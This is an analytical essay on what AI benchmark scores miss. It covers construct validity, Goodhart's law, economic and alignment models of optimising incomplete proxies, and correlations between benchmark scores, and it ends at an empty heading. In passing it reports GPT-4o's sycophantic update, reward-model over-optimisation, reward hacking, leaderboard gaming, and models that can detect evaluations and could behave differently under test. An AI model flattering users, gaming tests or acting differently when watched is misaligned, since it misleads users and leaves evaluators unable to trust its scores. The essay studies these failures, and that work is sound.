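# Missing knowledge in AI models and what benchmark scores can reveal about it

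## Benchmark scores and the knowledge they leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, run each new version through dozens of benchmarks and use the results to decide what to change next. This has worked, since the models can do far more than they could a few years ago. But a score covers only the tasks in the set. A model may have or lack a great deal of knowledge that no task tests, and the usual way to find out is to write another benchmark.

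### From answers to a score

Four things stay the same each time someone runs a benchmark, according to *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026): the definition of the task, the inputs, the reference answers and the scoring function. Only the system under test changes. The reference answers serve as the answer key, the source of correct answers on which the evaluation relies. In the simplest case a program sends the model *n* questions, compares each reply with the key, records *s* = 1 for a match and *s* = 0 otherwise, and takes the average:

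score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

MMLU is a widely used test of general knowledge. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes it as a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students collected from free online sources. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly.

Those options stand in for a construct, the ability or knowledge that the benchmark's makers want to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, where the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the construct. Construct validity is how far the score supports claims about the construct. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody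 can inspect a trait like personality directly.

Validity can fail for mundane reasons. Bean and colleagues point out that when a mathematics exam doesn't allow calculators, its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses the exam inherits those numbers, so a high score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with. If the benchmark's stated scope is mathematical problem solving, difficult arithmetic is a benchmark gap, meaning something within the scope that the items do not test.

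### What developers do with the scores

Training a large model costs too much for developers to try every idea at full size, so they run small experiments instead. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes how they typically judge these experiments on large suites of benchmarks. Evaluation-driven development means choosing data, training methods and releases by their effect on a set of scores.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, describes in detail how the team chose its benchmarks. The team prioritised science, medical and laboratory knowledge, mathematics and code, and selected 43 tasks, more than four times as many as for the previous generation. Small models do no better than chance on many of these tasks, so for early experiments the team used a finer measure, the probability that a model assigns to the correct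 answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The team also dropped tasks whose scores varied too much to guide a decision. It removed CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict the inputs or outputs of a piece of code, from the average because its noise would have overwhelmed the other tasks' scores, even though the team considered it a measure of "a relevant and unique capability".

That is a sensible engineering decision, and it also shows how an ability can come to count for less in development for reasons unrelated to its importance. The team held back four benchmarks until after release to guard against fitting the models too closely to the development tests, but each matched a broad capability the team was already targeting. These benchmarks could reveal that progress in mathematics was specific to the mathematics tests, but not that a subject outside the targeted areas had been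 neglected.

Scores also influence the decision to release a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a flawed update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update did well in a trial with a small number of users and on OpenAI's evaluation sets, which the company treats as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the scores and released it in April 2025. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. This was a fault of behaviour more than of knowledge, but the good scores could not reveal it because none of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy.

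After releasing a model, companies use its benchmark scores as advertising. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

### Goodhart's law

The worry that a measure becomes unreliable once people target it is older than AI benchmarks. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to reduce inflation by controlling something easier to influence. Each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far had the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and those for the chosen measures had broken down the most. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity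 is liable to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. In his encyclopedia entry on the subject, reposted on a central-banking blog as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the same period, using examples from schools and police forces. He argued that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more the number distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of his cases has a close parallel in AI. In an experiment in Texarkana, teaching contractors' pay depended on how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to items on the final test. Campbell still thought achievement tests could be good indicators as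 long as teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value when the scores became the goal.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audits of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (online edition 2009). The name now covers several distinct failures, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) set out to separate in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Goodhart himself has applied the law to predictive algorithms in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). This section relies only on the modest version that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people optimise it.

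However, a model can lack knowledge even when Goodhart's law doesn't apply. The Texarkana contractors made the test a poor measure of what it covered, but a developer acting in good faith can produce a model that has mastered everything in the benchmark and still lacks related knowledge that the benchmark doesn't test.

### What "missing" can mean

When a model gives a wrong answer, or nobody has seen it give a right one, one possible explanation is a model gap, meaning that the model lacks the knowledge or ability. The training data may never have contained the fact, or the model may have failed to learn it.

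The model may also have the knowledge and fail to produce it. In an example from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a model can fail to name the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet answer correctly when asked where Oasis played its first gig. To separate missing knowledge from failed recall, the researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it given the passage that originally led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer differently phrased questions in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning before answering. An ordinary accuracy score counts both kinds of failure the same way, although more training data might supply a missing fact and do little for one that the model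 has stored but cannot recall. Wikipedia is close to a best case because developers favour it as training material, so the storage figures may well be lower for knowledge that few documents contain.

Some knowledge is missing from a model's scores because no evaluation in the developer's set tests it. This is unscored knowledge, and the model may have it or lack it. For example, a chemistry benchmark with no questions on electrochemistry has a benchmark gap, but a model tested on it could still be excellent at electrochemistry. The number of topics a benchmark omits therefore doesn't show how many the model lacks.

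### Three claims and a reply

The case against relying on benchmark scores starts with the fact that models differing only in unscored knowledge get the same score. The score depends only on the models' answers to the benchmark's items, so a cleverer analysis of those answers cannot tell the models apart. Experiments are needed to show whether real models with equal scores differ much in what else they know.

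One claim is that developers neglect knowledge that benchmarks don't test because they focus on raising scores. This can happen without anyone intending it. When a team with a limited budget compares two changes to its training data, a change that improves only untested knowledge shows no gain, so the team chooses one that adds half a point. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) demonstrates the effect unusually directly. Its method, BETR, ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and by default keeps the top tenth of the text. Models trained on this selection matched the scores of models trained with a strong existing filter, using roughly half the computing power. When the researchers aimed the selection at a standard set of benchmarks, the models did best on those benchmarks "at the cost of broader capabilities".

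Writing more tests may not be enough, because some knowledge is arguably hard to score, with no cheap, agreed way to check whether a model has it. Judgement and taste are the usual examples. Competent editors can disagree about whether a paragraph is good, and paying several of them to read thousands of paragraphs is expensive. Benchmark makers mostly avoid such material. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score and 13.0% used human ratings. Wolfe notes that MMLU avoids open-ended answers because they are harder to grade. BIG-Bench Hard, which consists of 23 of the 204 tasks in a collection called BIG-Bench, excludes any task that needed more than multiple choice or exact matching.

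Training now favors what a program can check, as benchmarks do. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), described reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the major new stage of model training in 2025. A model attempts problems in areas such as mathematics and code, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* argues that better benchmarks ease the problem without ending it, because developers and models adapt to each new test.

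The main reply is that better scores bring general improvement. On this view, a developer who works on mathematics and science questions improves the model at most things, because the tasks draw on shared abilities and the model learns far more from the training data than the tests cover. Spillover is a change, for better or worse, in an unscored ability caused by work on a scored one. There is evidence for helpful spillover. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models and found that benchmarks of supposedly different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often rank the models about as similarly as benchmarks of the same capability do. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, models whose training data were selected to target 39 varied benchmarks also stayed competitive on ten standard benchmarks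 that the selection had not targeted.

All of this evidence relates one set of scores to another. Desai and colleagues reasonably left out benchmarks that need human scoring, because they wanted to automate theirs. So the dispute is about how far spillover reaches. If it extends well into the knowledge that nobody tests, two models with the same high score will rarely differ much, and neglecting that knowledge will do little damage. If it fades outside the areas that benchmarks share, high scores can coexist with large gaps for years.

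### Ten thousand topics

In a hypothetical field of 10,000 topics, 2,000 are easy to test. A model knows 99% of those and 60% of the other 8,000.

| Topics | Number | Known | Missing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to test | 2,000 | 1,980 | 20 | 99% |
| The rest | 8,000 | 4,800 | 3,200 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 6,780 | 3,220 | 67.8% |

The model scores 99% on a benchmark with items only from the easy topics, but its true coverage is 67.8%. This gap can arise even if every answer in the key is correct and every developer is honest. A second model that knows 90% of the harder topics would get the same score with a true coverage of 91.8%. Such a choice of items is plausible. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took their items exclusively from readily accessible datasets, while 7.0% relied exclusively on random sampling.

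The benchmark also skews incentives toward easy topics. Teaching the model its last 20 easy topics raises the score to 100% but adds only 0.2 points to true coverage. Teaching it 80 of the harder topics adds four times as much coverage but leaves the score unchanged. The problem would be smaller if learning easy topics also helped the model with harder ones. Suppose an earlier version knew 90% of the easy topics and 50% of the rest. Its true coverage was 58%, so the rise in the score from 90% to 99% correctly indicated an improvement across the field, even though neither score was close to the true level.

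A random sample from all 10,000 topics would correct the level of the score. With 200 topics, the tester should expect about 64 failures and an estimate near 68%, with a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 points either way. The tester would need a reference list, which is an outside list of what there is to know in the field, to draw the sample from. Someone would also have to grade the answers on the 160 or so sampled topics that are hard to test, which is the work the benchmark avoided. The sample would estimate how much knowledge is missing but identify only about 64 of the 3,220 missing topics, or 2%. A sample ten times as large would identify about 644.

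## Theory: what optimising a score does to what is not scored

In the example of 10,000 topics, a developer raised the score more by teaching 20 easy topics than by teaching 80 harder ones. Employers face a similar problem when they can measure only part of a job and must decide how much to pay for that part. Economists studied this problem long before language models, and several researchers have adapted the economic models to AI. Whether raising a score harms unscored knowledge depends on whether the work that raises the score helps or hinders the rest of the work.

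### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills tested in standardised exams, and thought a fixed wage would do less damage. Either side can be right in the paper's model.

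A teacher divides effort between basic skills (task 1) and higher-order thinking (task 2). The school values both, but it sees only a noisy measure of task 1 and pays a bonus of α for each unit of it. The model assumes that teachers do some work on task 2 without a bonus. The best bonus for the school to offer is then

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

Here B₁ and B₂ are how much the school gains from a little more effort on each task, σ² is the noise in the test, and r is how much the teacher dislikes risk. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other.

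The denominator shrinks the bonus only when the test is noisy, so the two camps disagree only about the numerator. Suppose B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ equal 1 and the test has no noise. If teaching basic skills leaves the teacher less energy to teach thinking, with C₁₂ = 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If the tasks are unrelated, with C₁₂ = 0, it is 1. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, with C₁₂ = −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5, and the school should pay more for test scores than the basic skills are worth on their own.

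Later in the paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom narrow the model so that the teacher's cost depends only on total effort. A larger reward for one task then always draws attention away from the others. In their example of a home-building contract, the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is courteous and careful, and a job done with no care at all is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all effort into punctuality, so the best contract pays a fixed sum. The builder's neglect of courtesy and care follows from the assumption about costs.

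In AI, the developer is in the teacher's position. A fixed wage would correspond to ignoring benchmark scores, which would leave developers with little to guide them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy looks more usable. They show that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and offer strong incentives only to the first. A developer could make one team responsible for hard-to-score knowledge and not judge that team by benchmarks. The work would be harder to separate than in a school, because both teams would be changing the same model.

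### Objectives that omit something

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an AI system that optimises an incomplete objective. People care about L attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one. Every attribute uses some of a shared resource, which limits how far they can all increase. The designers give the system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system raises that proxy as far as it can.

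The paper's example is a system that recommends content and affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. If the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, the system pushes those two to about 7.07 each and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. Utility may rise at first, since a little more revenue can be worth a little less diversity, but the system keeps making that trade long after it starts to reduce utility.

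Omitted attributes provably fall to their minimum. If one is above its minimum, the system can lower it slightly, spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy and get a higher proxy value, so that state cannot be the end point.

Utility falls without limit only under two further conditions. The first is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns guarantee this if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and if raising an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under these conditions, optimising any fixed proxy of this kind eventually takes utility below any given level.

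The unlimited fall doesn't carry over well to knowledge. A model that knows nothing about electrochemistry cannot know less, although it could do extra harm by stating falsehoods with confidence. Even the milder result, that every omitted attribute falls to its minimum, requires a resource constraint under which giving up any attribute makes room for another. That might hold for two sets of obscure facts when a small model lacks room for both. But losing ordinary reading comprehension would make a model worse at mathematical word problems, so a developer who wanted a high mathematics score would have no reason to let that happen.

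Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the set-up can help. One is to have the system hold every omitted attribute constant, so that each gain in the proxy is a real gain in utility. For a language model, this would mean improving the scored tasks without losing anything else, and a developer would need some way to check that nothing else had been lost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult.

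Their other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. This guarantees nothing if the system may behave arbitrarily badly, and the safest choice is then to switch it off at once. They therefore assume an efficient system, one that lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps the proxy. At each step, people put into the proxy the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources those attributes use. If the steps are small enough, improvement is guaranteed until the most important omitted attribute matters as much as those in the proxy. Combining both remedies and choosing the most and least important attributes at each step leads to the best outcome. Replacing saturated benchmarks resembles this procedure only if the replacements test what the model most needs to learn, which the proof assumes people can already identify.

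A proxy that includes every attribute can still be unsafe. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, extend the model to proxies that respond to everything people care about but balance those things wrongly. They describe a system that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If the objective puts enough weight on meals, the system will serve as many as possible and give up satisfaction altogether. In general, such a proxy can lead to any outcome in which no attribute could rise without another falling, even the one of these that people like least. Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies exist and point out that this does not make them likely. For benchmarks, their result means that a developer with a test for every subject could still do damage by weighting the scores badly when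 averaging them.

### A proof of under-investment

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) set out to prove the stronger claim that any optimised AI system puts too little effort into dimensions of quality that its evaluation does not cover. Their system divides its computation among N dimensions, and the evaluation covers K of them. The same mathematics applies to a developer dividing a training budget among subjects.

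Four of Wang and Huang's axioms lead to this result: quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the system responds to the evaluation, and its total effort cannot exceed a budget. They chose axioms that they thought no alignment researcher could deny. In their model, dimension i has true value wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards it with weight rᵢ. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives behaviour. The system acts as if an evaluated dimension were worth λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an unevaluated one only (1 − λ)wᵢ.

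The proof compares these effective values with the true ones. The ratio of effective to true value is lowest for unevaluated dimensions, at 1 − λ. At the best allocation, the last unit of effort must bring the same return in every dimension. If an unevaluated dimension received more effort than it would under the true values, every other dimension would also have to receive more to keep the returns equal, and the total would exceed the budget. So the unevaluated dimension receives less, except in edge cases where it would receive nothing either way.

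Suppose there are two dimensions, each with a true value of 1, and the evaluation covers only one of them, with a weight of 1. Suppose also that λ is 0.5 and quality is the square root of effort. With a budget of 100, the ideal split is 50 and 50, but the system spends 80 on the evaluated dimension and 20 on the other. Quality in the unevaluated dimension is 37% below the ideal, while total quality is only 5% below it. If the budget then triples, effort on the unevaluated dimension rises from 20 to 60. That is still below the new ideal of 150, but quality in that dimension is much higher than before. The shortfall Wang and Huang proved is relative to an ideal, so every untested dimension can still improve steadily.

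The more serious difficulty is an assumption that is not listed among the axioms. Wang and Huang write the quality of each dimension as qᵢ = gᵢ(eᵢ), so it depends only on the effort spent on that dimension. This rules out positive spillover, so work on mathematics, for example, can never improve a model's reasoning about law. Because the budget is also fixed, every unit of effort spent on a scored dimension is lost to the others. The main reply to worries about benchmarks is that language models do show positive spillover, so a proof that assumes they don't cannot settle the argument.

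Wang and Huang accept that an unevaluated dimension may "free-ride" on effort put into a related one, but maintain that under-investment persists as long as the relationship is imperfect. They don't prove this, but it holds in the example above if effort on the evaluated dimension adds just as much to the other one. The system then puts 90 into the evaluated dimension and 10 into the other, when the new ideal is 80 and 20. This under-investment does very little damage, though, because the quality of the unevaluated dimension is now only 6% below its ideal level, compared with 37% before.

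A fifth axiom concerns AI agents that use tools. Wang and Huang count one dimension of quality for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer who runs five tests per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Testing probably does fall behind in this way. However, Wang and Huang treat every pair as a separate thing to learn, and an agent that has learned to combine some tools may well be able to combine others.

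### Letting one kind of training affect two items

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, use a model that leaves spillover open. They adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework to a designer who publishes a benchmark and a lab that responds to it. The lab chooses amounts of several activities, such as pretraining or fine-tuning, which form a list *a*. A matrix A records how much each activity raises each benchmark item, so the results are

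y = Aa + ε

where ε is random noise with covariance Σ. The activities cost ½aᵀCa, which means that each additional unit costs more than the last. The designer gives the items weights *v* and publishes the score vᵀy.

The lab wants a high score but dislikes cost and risk, so it maximises

vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − (r/2)vᵀΣv

where r is its aversion to risk. The last term does not depend on *a*. Setting the derivative with respect to *a* to zero gives Aᵀv = Ca, and therefore

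a = C⁻¹Aᵀv

The lab puts more effort into activities that use few resources to raise heavily weighted items. Multiplying this effort by A gives the expected performance, Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ. Each entry of M measures how much one item improves when the designer puts more weight on another. It is large when the same activities help both items, and negative when activities that help one harm the other.

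Society values the items according to weights *w*. The designer wants the value of the improvements to exceed the lab's costs, including the cost of risk, by as much as possible, and so maximises

wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv

The best weights satisfy (M + rΣ)v = Mw, which gives

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

If the items have no noise, the designer should normally weight each one by its value to society. Noise reduces the weight an item should get, because a risk-averse lab won't invest much in an uncertain gain. Haupt and colleagues also apply the framework to real test items.

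A two-item example shows how much the outcome depends on spillover. Item 1 is in the benchmark and item 2 is not, so v = (1, 0). Each unit of effort the lab spends on general training, such as including good textbooks in the data, adds 1 to both items. Each unit it spends drilling the model on questions in the benchmark's style adds 2 to item 1 and x to item 2. C is the identity matrix, so each activity costs half the square of the effort spent on it.

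Since C is the identity, effort is Aᵀv = (1, 2), so the lab does one unit of general training and two of drilling. The score rises by 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and the unscored item changes by 1 + 2x. The last column of the table applies the same formula to a benchmark that gives both items a weight of 1.

| Effect of drilling on item 2 (x) | Change in item 1 | Change in item 2 when unscored | Change in item 2 when scored |
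|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | +1 | +2 |
| −0.5 | +5 | 0 | +1.25 |
| −1 | +5 | −1 | +1 |

The lab does the same thing in all three cases and reports the same gain of 5 points, so the score can't be used to tell whether the unscored knowledge grew, stayed the same or shrank. It grows if drilling does no harm, because general training improves it too. It shrinks if each unit of drilling takes away more than half a point, because the harm then outweighs the benefit of general training.

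The comparison with the last column partly supports the claim that developers neglect what they don't score. Item 2 does better when the benchmark includes it, by 1 + x², which is positive for every x. In that sense the incentives produce neglect, even without a fixed budget. But the claim matters much more if neglect means that models lose unscored knowledge or stop gaining it. Whether that happens depends on the sign of 1 + 2x, which theory alone doesn't determine.

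The value of x also affects how much weight a benchmark should get when the other item cannot be scored. The formula can treat the unscored item as having infinite noise, which gives it no weight. If society values both items equally and item 1 has no noise, the best weight for item 1 is 1 + (1 + 2x)/5, which is 1.2 when x is 0, 1 when x is −0.5 and 0.8 when x is −1. At x = −3 the weight reaches zero, and the lab would do better to ignore the benchmark. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly advise the school to offer a larger reward when the two kinds of work support each other and a smaller one when they conflict.

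The straight-line relationships in this example are a simplification. In an appendix, Haupt and colleagues allow returns to vary with effort, and M then depends on how much effort the lab is already making. A small amount of drilling might help a model with unscored material, for example by teaching it to follow instructions, while a large amount harms it. So positive spillover found at one level of effort may not hold at ten times that level.

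*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) frames the same issue in terms of learning theory. It describes a family of proxies, each with its own data, error measure and threshold for acceptable performance. Developers train on some of the proxies, and the question is whether success extends to the others. The paper recommends holding out entire proxies as well as individual examples, much as the Olmo 3 team held back four benchmarks. This is a good way to estimate x for knowledge that somebody can test, but it can't directly show what happens to hard-to-score knowledge, because a held-out benchmark also needs an answer key.

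### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The two-item example also shows a measure losing its value. If general training were the only activity, the items would always rise together and the score would be a perfect guide to item 2. Once the lab starts drilling, 5 points on the score correspond to a change of only 1 + 2x in item 2. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as causal Goodhart, one of four ways they think optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

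The causal variant occurs when an intervention changes the relationship. In the original example, pupils take two tests whose scores tend to agree, and a teacher then trains general test-taking skills. Both scores may rise, but they agree less than before because the teacher has changed one of the things that made them agree. A developer does much the same by training a model on the multiple-choice format. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with reward models, which developers train to predict how people would rate an answer. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

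Selecting by an imperfect measure is enough to cause regressional Goodhart, without any intervention. Suppose a developer trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. If the variance of true ability is three times that of the noise, a version that scores 4 points above average is on average only 3 points better, and the other point is luck. Some of this luck comes from training itself, because runs that differ only in their random seed produce different answers. Among small models, Haupt and colleagues found about three times as much of this variation on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, as on MMLU, after allowing for difficulty. Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional Goodhart as unavoidable, since every inexact measure has it. It is also fairly harmless, because the winning version is still likely to be better than most of the others.

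A measure can also work well over the ordinary range and fail at the top, which they call extremal Goodhart. They compare it to a wind gauge that gives false readings in winds stronger than it was designed for. Suppose a benchmark's answer key is wrong on 2% of items. This hardly matters for models that score between 40% and 80%, where a higher score nearly always means more knowledge. But a model can only score above 98% by reproducing some of the key's errors, so at that level a higher score may be a sign of memorised answers.

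In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. The Texarkana contractors did this when they taught pupils the answers, and a company does it when it submits a specially tuned model to each leaderboard. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described its own models as too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but said it was plausible that later systems could. That assessment is now out of date, as there is direct evidence that leading models can recognise when they are being evaluated, which means they could behave differently during a test.

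The variants need different remedies. Repeating training runs reduces the luck in a score, and correcting the answer key keeps the score useful over a wider range. Neither would help in the two-item example, where the benchmark measures item 1 perfectly and the only problem is what drilling does to item 2.

### Is the measurement of AI inherently unstable?

Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco think these failures are inevitable. In their 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, they call the measurement of AI "inherently unstable" and describe the decay of benchmarks as structural, not accidental. They believe AI makes an old problem worse because benchmarks feed directly into what the model optimises, with no person in between who might miss a chance to game the benchmark or decline to take it.

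Their evidence includes contamination, where benchmark material gets into the training data. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally included parts of several benchmarks in GPT-4's training set, and the report on Meta's Llama 2 identified similar problems. The three authors accept that some of the gains on leaderboards since then reflect real abilities that transfer to new situations. They overstate how direct the connection is, because although training on automatically checked problems works roughly as they describe, people still make many of the decisions that benchmarks influence. The Olmo 3 team, for example, chose which tasks to average and which to drop.

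The two-item model supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. If the designer doubles the weight on item 1, the lab doubles its effort and both changes double, so the score is as good a guide to item 2 as it was before. The score becomes a worse guide when the lab's options change, not simply when the pressure increases. If x is −0.4, the score rises by 5 and the unscored item by 0.2. If drilling then becomes half as expensive, the lab does four units of it, the score rises by 9 and the unscored item falls by 0.6. Competition plausibly has this effect, since companies that depend on their scores have good reason to look for cheaper ways of raising them. A benchmark that has been harmless for years could therefore start doing damage just as progress on it speeds up.

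A measure can also become less reliable without making outcomes worse. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ. If both the goal and the error are normally distributed and the goal varies more, then as selection on M becomes stricter, the correlation between M and G among the selected cases shrinks towards zero while G keeps rising. They call this case benign. A benchmark in this condition no longer ranks the best models reliably, but choosing models by their scores still leads to better ones.

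Occasional enormous errors do more harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Leaked answers could produce errors like this, with most scores off by a point or two and a few by 40. Majka and El-Mhamdi work through a worse case, in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Selecting hard enough on the measure then drives the goal to its minimum. Benchmarks would behave like this if the developers of the weakest models were the most likely to train on the answers.

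In the opposite case, where very large values of the goal are common and very large errors are not, earlier work that Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise finds no Goodhart effect. Theory therefore predicts decay only under certain conditions, and the essay's statement that "theory requires that metrics for benchmarking AI models decay" is too strong. The essay's argument is stronger for deliberate manipulation. Its example is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. The two-item model assumes that the lab can improve performance but cannot tamper with the measurement, so its results do not apply to a developer or a model that does the equivalent.

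The essay's proposed remedies include expiry dates for benchmarks and several measures that are not combined into a single score. Its case for separate measures depends on the claim that gains in one area "do not reliably predict performance in another". This claim about spillover needs measurements to support it, but in the two-item model the remedy makes sense even if the claim is wrong. If someone can write a test for item 2, adding it to the benchmark improves item 2 by 1 + x², whether drilling helps or harms.

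## Correlations between benchmarks

Published scores are the easiest place to look for spillover. If work on one ability tends to improve the others, models that do well on one benchmark should also do well on benchmarks that test quite different things. They usually do, and this is the best evidence that a high score indicates broad knowledge.

### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, measured the agreement between 17 benchmarks using rank correlation. This ignores the size of the scores and compares only the order in which two benchmarks place the same models. It is 1 if the orders match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* models it equals

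ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where *d* is the difference between a model's positions in the two orders. Suppose a mathematics test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and a coding test ranks them C, A, B, D, E. C is two places higher on the coding test, and A and B are each one place lower, so Σd² = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and ρ = 0.7.

The median correlation across all of Epoch's benchmark pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A mathematics benchmark therefore typically predicts the order of models on a coding benchmark almost as well as another coding benchmark does. Some pairs had only five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

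Principal component analysis summarises a whole table of scores at once. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, it finds the weighted sum of them that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This is the first component. The second component accounts for as much as possible of the variation that remains, and so on. If every pair of *k* benchmarks had the same correlation *r*, the first component would hold

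[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

of the variance. For 12 benchmarks, that is 8% if they are unrelated and 81% if *r* is 0.79. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard with a mean correlation of 0.79, and the first component held 79.4% of the variance.

Other collections of scores give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Factor analysis is a related method, used to look for hidden causes of what the benchmarks share. A single factor explained 75% of the variance. In people, the first component of a set of cognitive tests typically explains 40–60%.

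The share was lower, about half, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. It covered a wider mix of benchmarks, and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. The first component still gave every listed benchmark a positive weight, mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, so Epoch called it "general capability". The second component was only borderline distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weights to agentic tasks, in which a model operates software over many steps, and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

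Correlations between benchmarks can be used to predict scores without running the tests. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though less than a quarter of the possible scores were available. They hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest, describing each model by its overall level and two other numbers. The median error was 4.6 points. They also found five benchmarks from which they could predict a model's other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. That figure somewhat understates the error, because it counts the five known scores as perfect predictions and the researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same data.

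### One ability or many separate efforts

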